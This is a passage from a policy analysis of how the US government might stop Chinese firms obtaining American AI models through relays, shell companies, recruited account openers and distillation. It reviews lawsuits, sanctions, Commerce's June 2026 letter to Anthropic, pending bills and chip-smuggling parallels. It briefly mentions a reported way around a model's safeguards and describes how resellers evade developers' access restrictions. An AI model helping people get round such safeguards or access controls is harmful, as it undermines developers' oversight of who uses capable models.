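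The suit broke up one service and identified some of the people behind it, but it did not end the trade. By November 2026, Google's investigators were describing a growing market in stolen AI access. The suit also involved customers who had been robbed and images that nobody would defend in court, advantages that a suit against an ordinary relay would lack.

Google used the same approach in November 2025 against the sellers of Lighthouse, a China-based kit for stealing payment card details by text message. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Google sued 25 John Does in New York to unmask them and disrupt their business. So a company can sue a China-based operation this way, at least when the operation has more than a million victims.

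Public accounts of the relay trade describe no American prosecution for running a relay. Sealed charges would not appear in them, but prosecutors who wanted to deter other operators would have good reason to announce a case.

Prosecutors have acted against comparable networks without arresting anyone. In October 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 41 internet domains it linked to Russian intelligence, while Microsoft brought a civil case for another 66, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In September 2026 the department and the Treasury acted jointly against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run marketplace serving scammers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that officials also froze $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day. Forfeiture can also cover equipment,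 such as the satellite terminals that scam centres use to get online, according to Foley & Lardner's *D.C. U.S. Attorney’s Office Seizes on Crypto Crime Enforcement Opportunity*.

Relays could in principle face the same treatment. But a relay's customers mostly get what they wanted, so they have less reason to complain to the police than people who lose their savings to a scam. A prosecutor with limited staff might reasonably give relays lower priority.

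### Pressing the businesses that relays depend on

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, November 2026) proposes that Washington use its existing powers against resellers. It describes sellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The advantage of the proposal is that Washington would not have to wait for Congress. How far enforcement could go depends on which of the sellers, platforms, payment services and accounts American authorities can reach.

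The shops and payment services that resellers use are hard to act against. Alibaba owns Taobao, its affiliate Ant runs Alipay, and Tencent owns WeChat. None has a duty to enforce Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic is trying to keep all three companies away from Claude. The US government could threaten them with sanctions, but that would be an enormous step just to stop small traders.

GitHub, an American company, could remove a seller's advertisements, but removing the relay software would be a mistake. Willison (2026) notes that the two main programs are legitimate open-source products that any company can use to spread requests across its own API credentials. Deleting them would inconvenience those companies and do little to stop relay operators, who already have copies.

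American hosting companies are a better target, since a few of them hosted the cluster of 304 relays that Team Cymru examined. Court orders also work well against American registries, which keep the master records of domain names. American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme* describes a seizure that succeeded because the registry Verisign cooperated, unlike "bulletproof" hosts, which sell hosting to criminals and promise to ignore legal demands. The article also explains that the quick takedown procedure under American copyright law does not cover general fraud, so a developer can't use it merely because a relay breaks the developer's terms.

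The most promising targets may be the shell companies that some resellers create to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, relaying a report in the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, places them in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. A shell company in the United States has a registration, probably a bank account, and a signed agreement that may contain a false statement, all of which would give a prosecutor strong evidence. A large customer contract may also supply many more users than a single subscription, so ending one could cut off more of them.

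Feldman and colleagues are right that the legal tools exist, but they go too far in calling all the resale illegal. A relay that resells honestly bought accounts may break no American criminal law.

### Operators beyond the reach of American courts

American fraud law can apply to an operator in Beijing whose messages pass through American computers, but he would be hard to bring to trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and China does not extradite its own citizens. An indictment would make travel risky for him and alert banks to him, but he could keep working.

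Chinese authorities could stop him under registration rules that, as Qian found, most relays ignore without punishment. The rules are part of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, and cover services offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned about the risk relays pose to Chinese data. If Beijing did crack down, it would do so for reasons like protecting that data, and it might spare relays that Chinese companies find useful.

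People in other countries now open some of the accounts. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes Chinese resellers who travelled through Indonesia by motorcycle, looking for people willing to open and verify Claude accounts. Anthropic serves Indonesia, so the customer's country does not look suspicious. One woman opened an account with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited about 20 others did not know the name of the business.

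Indonesian police could question these women, but neither could lead them far up the chain. Low prices also make bans less effective. A completed job paid about $3, shared between the recruiter and the person who opened the account. That is a tenth of the $30 price of a borrowed identity estimated from Worldcoin scans, so an operator can afford to lose accounts much more often. The brokers who supply the cards and instructions would be more useful targets, and they advertise on social media under names that investigators can follow.

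### The Entity List and sanctions

Governments can also act against the large companies that benefit from these routes. The United States can add them to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens American national security or foreign policy. They don't have to prove a crime, and the company gets no trial.

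The list has a serious weakness for this purpose because it restricts only items that export law covers. If hosted access is not an export, an American developer can keep selling it to a listed company. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling American models while developing GLM-5.3. Listing may still make it harder for a company to get chips and may damage its reputation.

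Treasury sanctions could do more. Cremean writes that export controls focus on the goods, while sanctions focus on the parties to a deal. When the Treasury blocks a company, Americans generally can't do business with it, including selling it services. The block automatically covers any company that is at least 50% owned by blocked parties. Sanctioning a Chinese parent would therefore cut its majority-owned Singapore subsidiary off from every American developer's services at once, including OpenAI's and Google's.

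The Treasury has used such powers on cloud services before, in its sanctions on Russia, as the Harvard essay notes. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires the president to declare an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. It also protects trade in "informational materials", and a sanctioned company's American partners might argue that this covers a model's answers. A separate law from 2023 allows sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. To use it against a distiller, the government would have to explain how answers that a developer sends to millions of customers can be secret. It would have a stronger case that the hidden reasoning behind those answers is a trade secret.

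In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. The Atlantic Council links the announcement to speculation that Moonshot used American companies' work to train its Kimi K3 model. No sanction or Entity List addition specifically for distillation has since become public.

One reason for caution about sanctions is that Americans use Chinese models too. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. If the Treasury blocked a popular developer, every American company that paid it would have to stop, but people who had already downloaded its weights would still have them. Sanctions would punish distillation and might discourage other companies from trying it, but they would not prevent a determined company from opening more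 accounts under false names.

### The letter to Anthropic

The most drastic use of existing law so far was against an American developer. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their frontier models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order expressly ruled out any mandatory scheme or federal licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

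Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials on a call about a way around the model's safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* dates the call to Thursday, June 11. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter imposing a licence requirement that covered foreigners everywhere, except US permanent residents. The letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice.

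Bloomberg published the letter four days later, which let lawyers examine Commerce's two grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. But it calls a worldwide ban on these grounds unprecedented, because the regulation is tied to particular countries and most foreigners have no connection with them.

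On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter's exemption, which applied only to Mythos 5 and covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the public version, returned on July 1 with added safeguards, 19 days after the first letter. According to the National Law Review, Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

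For those 19 days, the letter closed every route to Fable 5, which no ban had achieved, because no relay can forward a request to a model that is switched off. Switching the model off also cut off legitimate users.

### Arguments for and against the letter

The best argument for acting this way is speed. If Sacks was right that the weakness gave people a working cyberweapon, a normal rule with weeks of public comment would have come far too late. Secrecy can also help, since publishing the order would have shown attackers where to look. The government could also act without a new statute while Congress debated the subject. Chris McGuire, the former official who wants Chinese-headquartered companies kept off the best models, credited the administration on ChinaTalk with accepting that such capabilities need regulation.

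But he called the result an "insane situation". Canadians lost access to the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* describes new calls for countries to build AI that does not depend on the United States.

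The ban also removed a tool from people who defend computer systems. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, objects that these defenders had no warning or time to prepare. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a security researcher who had seen the findings and said the testers had asked the model what any defender would ask. R Street adds that all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that withdraws a model for each flaw will keep withdrawing models indefinitely.

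Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, which the United States can't switch off by letter. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and American government evaluators judged it about six months behind the leading American models. Nobody has measured how many customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

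The quick reversal is harder to interpret, because the government never published a standard that the model had failed or the evidence that it later passed. If the new safeguards fixed a serious weakness, the letter worked and officials were right to lift it. If the weakness was as minor as Anthropic said, they had shut down two models over very little. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. A published standard would have made it easier for the government to show that it had not singled out a company it disliked.

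BIS had used a letter in much the same way in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Sales resumed that July, again without any public document.

### Whether a licensing system now exists

A licence is a permission someone must have before acting. The executive order of June 2 created no licence in that sense, because developers could decline to take part. But later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and gave the government their names. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies'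 releases.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the events of June support that description. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request and then lost two models within a day or so. Even if nobody made a threat, any developer that later received a similar request knew that refusing could have the same result. Days after the letter, McGuire similarly said that the supposedly voluntary regime was in effect mandatory.

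The description doesn't fit every model. Sacks has said that the order should apply only to models with a large jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to each new version, so developers may not need anyone's permission for most releases. But they can't be sure which releases are exempt. By October the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner lists which models it covers among the open questions.

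In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may need to review dangerous models before release, but objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion. She points out that export rules have long set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its own tests classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the capability level that triggers a review and the deadline for finishing it. This is a good answer to the argument for secrecy, because attackers learn very little from a threshold or a deadline.

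Government approval also doesn't fix an earlier weakness, because the June 26 letter gave access to whole organisations, much as Anthropic's own list did in April.

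## Closing a route by statute or general rule

A Singapore company with a Chinese parent can buy access to some American models in its own name without breaking American law, so prosecutors have nothing to charge it with. A government that wants to end such sales has to change the law for every company in the same position. Drafters must decide which models the law covers, which acts it forbids, and how much Chinese ownership brings a company under it. They must also decide what suppliers have to find out about their customers, whom to exempt, and who will enforce the rule.

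### The texts in December 2026

The broadest proposal is the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled items much as it licenses exports. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats back a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

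The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (the Model Theft bill), which deals with distillation, would require the government to identify foreign companies that copy American models without permission, publish their names and consider penalties. The committee vote in April was 43–0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

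Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a good bill to attach other measures to. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the final version by December 3, all concerning chips or the machines that make them. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Model Theft bill was not among the three, though the final text had not yet appeared.

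*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

| Text | Does it reach hosted models? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access bill | Probably, once Commerce writes a rule | Passed the House in January 2026; not passed by the Senate as of mid-November |
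| Model Theft bill | Yes, but it targets copying and the sale of accounts, not ordinary use | Approved by a House committee in April 2026; not among the measures reported as cleared for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No, only chips and the remote use of chips | Cleared for the final defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Only through voluntary standards | Introduced in October 2026 and sent to a House committee |
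| Customer-identification rule for cloud providers | Not clearly; it covers rented computing | Proposed in January 2024; no final rule by late 2025 |
| 50% affiliates rule | Only if hosted access counts as an export | Issued in September 2025; suspended that November for one year |

In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found in October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation.

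### Which models the rule covers

A drafter can define the covered models by the computing power used to train them. The Biden administration's control on model weights, for example, applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers can calculate this number before release, so they know whether the rule will cover a model. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The rule would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

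A test of what the model can do tracks the danger more closely, but somebody has to run it, and a developer may learn late that it needs a licence. The government can also name models one by one, as it did in its June letter to Anthropic. This is quick, but it leaves out every later model until officials add it.

The Model Theft bill defines the models it covers by how their developers sell them. It covers "closed-source" models, whose American owner keeps the weights private and controls access through terms of service. The bill sets no minimum ability, so it covers a small company's translation model as well as Mythos. This does little harm because the bill doesn't restrict ordinary sales, but a licensing rule with the same definition would require paperwork for trivial products.

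The Remote Access bill covers any "item" under American export jurisdiction if the commerce secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It does not mention AI models, but Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* interprets it as covering software that customers use online as well as rented computing power, and CNAS expects it to cover model APIs. Both are probably right, since a foreign customer who sends a request to a hosted model is using American software and weights. A company fighting a licence requirement could still argue that a customer who receives only text never had access to the weights, which would revive the dispute over whether hosted access is an export. Drafters could prevent that argument by naming hosted models in the definition.

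### Banning use, resale or supply

A ban on use targets the people the government wants to exclude, but most of them live abroad and will never appear in an American court. A ban on resale targets the relay operators, who also mostly live abroad and already ignore the developers' terms. A ban on supply applies to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which will obey it because they have American offices, bank accounts and lawyers. It can therefore end open sales to foreign subsidiaries within days. It does much less to stop customers who hide their identity, because the supplier does not know it is serving them.

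The Remote Access bill would allow penalties for gaining or providing forbidden access. The Model Theft bill targets foreign companies that extract a model's abilities in order to build another model, and "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign entities that knowingly sell or arrange accounts for barred customers. It puts no new duty on suppliers.

The second definition would cover many relays and the merchants who supply them, but it has gaps. It applies only to accounts that let customers evade restrictions on *location*. Anthropic serves Singapore, so a relay that sells Claude to a Chinese-owned company there is evading an ownership rule, which a court might not treat as a restriction on location. The definition also excludes American operators, including the shell companies that some resellers set up in the United States. The government's assessment covers only providers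 that have a Chinese or other listed connection or that carry out extraction themselves, so it could miss an independent Indonesian merchant who sold accounts to Chinese customers.

### The ownership threshold

The Commerce Department's affiliates rule shows how a percentage test works. Before September 29, 2025, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. The new rule extended them to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. It adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 25% each are enough. In a chain of majority holdings, it tests each holding separately instead of multiplying the percentages.

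Suppliers can apply an ownership threshold using shareholding records, when they can get them, but owners can arrange their holdings to avoid it. A Chinese parent with 60% of a Singapore subsidiary could sell 11 percentage points to a friendly investor, keep 49% and still choose the directors. The exact wording also matters, because "at least 50%" covers a joint venture split equally between a listed company and a local partner, while "more than 50%", the phrase in Anthropic's rule, does not.

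The Model Theft bill instead uses the location of the "ultimate parent company" headquarters as its test, and also covers anyone acting under the direction or control of a company in a listed country. It would probably still cover the parent with 49%. But the bill doesn't define "ultimate parent", and a supplier can look up a shareholding much more easily than it can find out who directs a company. A drafter could combine the tests by presuming control at 50% ownership or more and letting the government prove it below that.

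A lower threshold covers more companies that China does not control, such as a listed Asian manufacturer with a large Chinese minority shareholder. A low threshold therefore suits disclosure better than refusal. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, an honest customer would only have had to fill in a form naming the people who held 25% or more of it, whereas refusing it access at that threshold could force it to drop a product.

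Commerce suspended the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Without an extension the rule returns automatically, so an exporter has to check the current regulations before relying on the suspension. An agency can withdraw a general rule as quickly as it issued it, and withdrawing a rule that matters to a foreign government can serve as a concession in negotiations. A statute is harder to give up this way, unless it leaves the details to the same agency.

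### What a supplier must know

If a rule punishes only suppliers who actually know that a customer is barred, suppliers are safest asking few questions. If it punishes every forbidden sale, a supplier fooled by good forgeries is liable, just like one that never checked. Suppliers are then likely to refuse whole countries rather than take the risk.

The middle course is negligence, under which a supplier is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. The Remote Access bill includes this standard, but oddly puts it in the definition of remote access, which covers access by a foreign person "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Read literally, these words describe the customer's state of mind, though the bill also allows penalties for whoever provides the access. The text doesn't settle whether a supplier's own care counts as a defence. For criminal charges, the bill keeps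 the stricter proof of intent that export law already requires.

The affiliates rule requires suppliers to investigate when ownership information is missing. An exporter that knows a listed company is among a customer's owners must determine the size of the stake or, if it can't, get a licence. The disadvantage of a secretive ownership structure therefore falls on the company that chose it.

The Model Theft bill applies to account sellers only if they act "knowingly and intentionally". This protects people like the Indonesian woman who opened a Claude account for about a dollar without learning who would use it, but it also helps a professional merchant who avoids asking who would use the account. A drafter could cover the merchant by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

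### Customer checks and records

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 is the most detailed American model for a know-your-customer duty on cloud companies. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. They would have had to collect names, physical and email addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, IP addresses and the identities of beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. American providers would also have had to ensure their foreign resellers did the same. A separate provision would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

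The proposal covered infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose, such as a server rented from Amazon. Someone who sends questions to Claude can't run their own software that way, so the duty probably would not have applied to a developer's own API. It could still have affected relays, since some run on servers rented from American companies. Investigators could then have looked for false names on server contracts as well as on model accounts.

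Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule by late 2025. Meanwhile, President Trump revoked the executive order underlying the requirement to report large training runs, but an older order still supports the identity checks. According to NDTV Profit, JPMorgan's analysts thought the Remote Access bill could lead the United States to require Asian cloud companies to verify customers and obtain licences.

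A rule could spare small customers by requiring checks only above a certain level of spending, but the threshold would have to apply to the combined spending of all accounts that share a card, an address or some other link. The supplier would therefore already need to be looking for such links. A threshold applied to each account separately would fail to catch the people it is meant for, because the accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and MiniMax were, on average, no busier than an ordinary customer's.

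The records are useful only if someone can compare them. CNAS proposes letting companies share technical signals about a campaign, including coded fingerprints of prompts, but not the prompts or legitimate users' details. It asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to issue joint guidance that such sharing does not breach antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers. The voluntary standards in the AI Cyber Defense Act could support this sharing. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, would also work with industry on a common definition of a distillation attack.

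### Exemptions for research and allies

Under the Model Theft bill, training that complies with the developer's terms is never an attack. This protects customers who have permission, but it lets private companies decide where the offence begins. By tightening its terms, a developer could turn conduct that was lawful under the bill into grounds for sanctions.

Under the bill, any unauthorised extraction is an attack if it breaks a contractual ban on using a model's answers to train another model. The definition requires no deception and sets no minimum quantity. A Canadian doctoral student who trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would meet the definition and so become an "entity of concern". Officials would have little reason to pursue the case, but a cautious university might forbid the work anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, a think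 tank, supports action against large-scale copying and asks for targeted changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research.

CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation sets a better boundary. It requires extraction "at scale" for a foreign adversary or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. The student would meet neither condition. A drafter would still have to specify how much extraction is "at scale", and should count linked accounts together for the reason given above.

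The Model Theft bill also protects services that disguise a user's location so that people in closed countries can access the internet for free expression. Without this protection, a company that provides virtual private networks to Chinese dissidents might count as an account seller. The bill's sanctions have separate exceptions, including ones for humanitarian aid and American intelligence work.

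The Remote Access bill does not exempt allies, because its definition of remote access covers foreign persons everywhere. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems, proposes easier access for NATO countries and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan if they meet security standards (*America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress*, The Blaze, 2026). An exemption based only on the customer's location would include a Chinese company's Tokyo subsidiary, so the exemption would also need an ownership test.

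### Transition and penalties

A delay before a ban lets customers of a hosted model stockpile its answers, much as buyers stockpile physical goods. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, so a distiller with 90 days' notice could collect a great many answers. But ordinary customers need time to move their products to another model. The drafter can give them that time by banning new accounts at once and letting existing customers continue at their past level of use for a few months.

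The affiliates rule took effect immediately, except that a temporary licence allowed a limited set of transactions for 60 days. The Model Theft bill contains no transition provisions for customers, who need none because it does not ban ordinary use. The Remote Access bill leaves any transition provisions to Commerce.

Its penalties are those of existing export law: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful offence, and a civil fine of $300,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For large suppliers, the fine based on transaction value matters more. On a $20 million contract it would be $40 million, while $300,000 would be a minor expense. Neither sum would deter a relay operator in Beijing with no American assets.

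### Who decides and enforces

The Model Theft bill, as introduced, required the State Department to make the assessment and keep the public list, and Commerce to consult companies and write the report. The June version gives all of this to Commerce, which already runs the Entity List. This is sensible because a company would otherwise have to answer to two departments over the same accusation.

The timetable still has a defect. The first assessment is due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and officials must vote within 210 days on adding offenders to the Entity List. That vote covers only conduct after the assessment. If the government uses all the time it has, the compulsory vote will cover 30 days of conduct and miss every campaign that prompted the bill. The president could still sanction companies for the earlier campaigns. A drafter could fix the defect by requiring a vote on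 every company the assessment identifies.

Evidence is a harder problem, because officials may infer intent to copy a model from the volume, timing and coordination of requests, each of which can have an innocent explanation. Developers use the same signals. Most of the records will come from the accusing developer, and the June text gives the accused company no procedure for contesting its listing. Its name can stay on the public list for up to five years.

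The best answer to this comes from Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or another independent body, learn to verify an attack for itself before anyone imposes sanctions. It would need to distinguish a company that ran an extraction campaign from one that only trained on data already circulating in public. Checking this would slow the government down, but delay matters less for sanctions than for a ban, because the developer can close the accounts in the meantime.

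### Competing proposals

Fedasiuk argues that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer who receives answers can rearrange them into training data. He would instead punish fraud by companies that use fake accounts and evasion systems, and treat those that learn from the open internet or from openly available models as fair competitors. This is narrower than the Model Theft bill, which also covers a company that uses its real name and breaks a no-training clause. Violations of his rule are easier to prove, and the rule is easier to defend abroad, but the bill is better suited to subsidiaries, which don't need false names to buy answers in bulk.

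Under the bill, companies would face harsher consequences if caught, but each would keep its access until somebody identified it. The bill would make case-by-case enforcement more organised and regular without by itself ending any route for everyone. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates its effect when it argues that the bill would close a loophole through which China gets around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

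The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in April 2026, recommending that remote access to controlled computing or "model capability" be treated as equivalent to an export. That reasoning covers Claude as well as Nvidia chips. But the licence requirement it recommends applies only to cloud access to chips. For models, the committee relies on the Remote Access bill and on treating extraction as industrial espionage. If Congress adopted only the licence requirement, it would not affect the sale of model access in Singapore.

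CNAS would start with a presidential order under the emergency powers law that supports most sanctions. The order would let the government forbid Americans to provide computing or model access to a designated company, without freezing its property. CNAS would first put full sanctions on the intermediaries in documented campaigns and apply only the service ban to Chinese developers. If the developers continued, it would extend full sanctions to them. It also wants relays added to the Entity List and suppliers advised to watch for successors that use the same staff, servers or payment channels.

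A practical advantage of this gradual approach is that a service ban would still let American companies pay for Chinese models, while full sanctions would not. CNAS is less clear about whether this approach requires Congress to act. It first presents the order as a way past the limits of the Entity List, then warns that without the Remote Access bill such designations could not fully stop American hosts from answering a designated company's requests. The first account is more convincing, because a ban on providing a service applies whether or not the service is an export. CNAS's better reason for legislation is that a later president can cancel an order.

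### Cost, privacy, lost customers and age

For nearly twenty years, American cloud companies have built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing services are not exports. Crowell & Moring expect the Remote Access bill to disrupt those systems. Customer checks would take a larger share of revenue from small companies. If checking a business customer costs $50, OpenAI would hardly notice it on a $1 million contract, but an aggregator whose typical customer pays $10 a month would lose five months' revenue from each one. Strict checks could therefore drive out small, lawful intermediaries and push their customers to the relays.

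Privacy is a reason to collect less customer data. A cloud company that must keep owners' identities, payment details and internet addresses for years becomes a better target for thieves, and account merchants buy stolen identities. A rule can reduce this risk by letting suppliers keep proof that they checked a customer's identity and delete their copy of the document. Investigators would lose some evidence, but ownership records and payment details usually help them more than a copy of a passport.

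Choudhary's main fear is that suppliers unsure of who is allowed access will block customers whom nobody meant to exclude, and that those customers will turn to Chinese companies. The argument is strongest for businesses in friendly countries, which have done nothing wrong and can choose another supplier. He would keep the Remote Access bill and add clear thresholds, deadlines for licence decisions, appeals, and protection for suppliers that check customers in good faith. He would also treat ordinary use of a monitored model much more leniently than a transfer of weights.

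These changes would make the bill more predictable, but it would also go out of date sooner, because technical progress tends to overtake clear thresholds. Choudhary proposes a periodic review to update or retire old controls. A drafter could make the review harder to ignore by having each threshold expire after, say, two years unless Commerce renews it and publishes its reasons. However, a busy agency might miss the deadline and let a control lapse by accident.

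### A Singapore subsidiary under three sets of rules

Suppose a software company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary buys access to a GPT model from OpenAI in its own name and uses it to write customer-service software. The United States has not sanctioned the parent or put it on the Entity List.

Under present law, OpenAI can make the sale without a licence or refuse it, as Anthropic would. Adding the parent to the Entity List would change little, even if the affiliates rule were in force and extended the listing to the subsidiary, because the list affects the sale only if hosted access counts as an export. Treasury sanctions on the parent would end the sale immediately.

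If enacted, the Remote Access bill would restrict access to the model only after Commerce determined that its use could pose a serious risk and then required a licence. If Commerce required one for hosted access by any company whose ultimate parent is in China, OpenAI would have to stop serving the subsidiary until it got a licence, however harmless the software. If the subsidiary had hidden its ownership, OpenAI's liability would probably depend on how carefully it had checked.

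Under the Model Theft bill, the subsidiary is an "entity of concern" from the start because of its parent, but that status alone prohibits nothing, so it can keep buying access and writing software. If it violates OpenAI's terms by sending the answers to Shenzhen to train the parent's own model, it has carried out an extraction attack, even though it used its real name and paid its bills.

| What the subsidiary does | Present law | Remote Access bill, with the licence rule above | Model Theft bill |
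|---|---|---|---|
| Buys access openly for ordinary work | Lawful | OpenAI needs a licence | Lawful |
| Trains the parent's model on the answers, against the terms | Breach of contract; sanctions possible under general powers | OpenAI needs a licence, whatever the later use | Extraction attack; public listing and sanctions possible |
| Uses Claude through a relay that conceals its owner | Breach of Anthropic's terms; possibly fraud | Both the relay and the subsidiary may break the law | Ordinary use is not an attack; the relay may fall outside the definition of an account seller |

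The licence rule would quickly stop OpenAI's open sale to the subsidiary, because OpenAI knows who its customer is and would obey. The subsidiary could then turn to a relay. That would be its first breach of the law, and OpenAI could no longer see who was using its models.

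## What AI chip controls show about the two methods

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, far longer than it has tried to restrict the use of models. It has both prosecuted smugglers case by case and changed the rules for everyone, so the chip controls provide the longest record of how the two methods perform.

### How chips resemble hosted access

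Chip smugglers and relay operators hide their activity in similar ways. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) draws on journalists' interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of the sellers worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relied on simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Foreign subsidiaries matter in both trades, as do intermediaries who don't ask who the final customer is.

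The main difference between chips and model access is that customs officers can count chips and stop them at a border. In June 2026 the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) described the seizure of 72 servers declared as ordinary computer parts. But after a chip has arrived, its designer cannot switch it off remotely, and it may run for years. If the police catch a smuggler a year late, his customers still have their hardware, whereas a developer that bans an account late still ends that account's access to the model.

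A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre does not own them, and the data centre can end its access at any time, just as a model's host can end a user's access. The rental trade is therefore a better guide to model access than chip smuggling is.

### Estimates of the chips that got through

Researchers often measure smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. CNAS made its estimate for 2024 by simulating two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send part of the stock to China.

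Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways, by estimating how many chips left lawful supply chains and how many chips dealers sold inside China. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) counted only the cases it could find in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

| Source | What it covers | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
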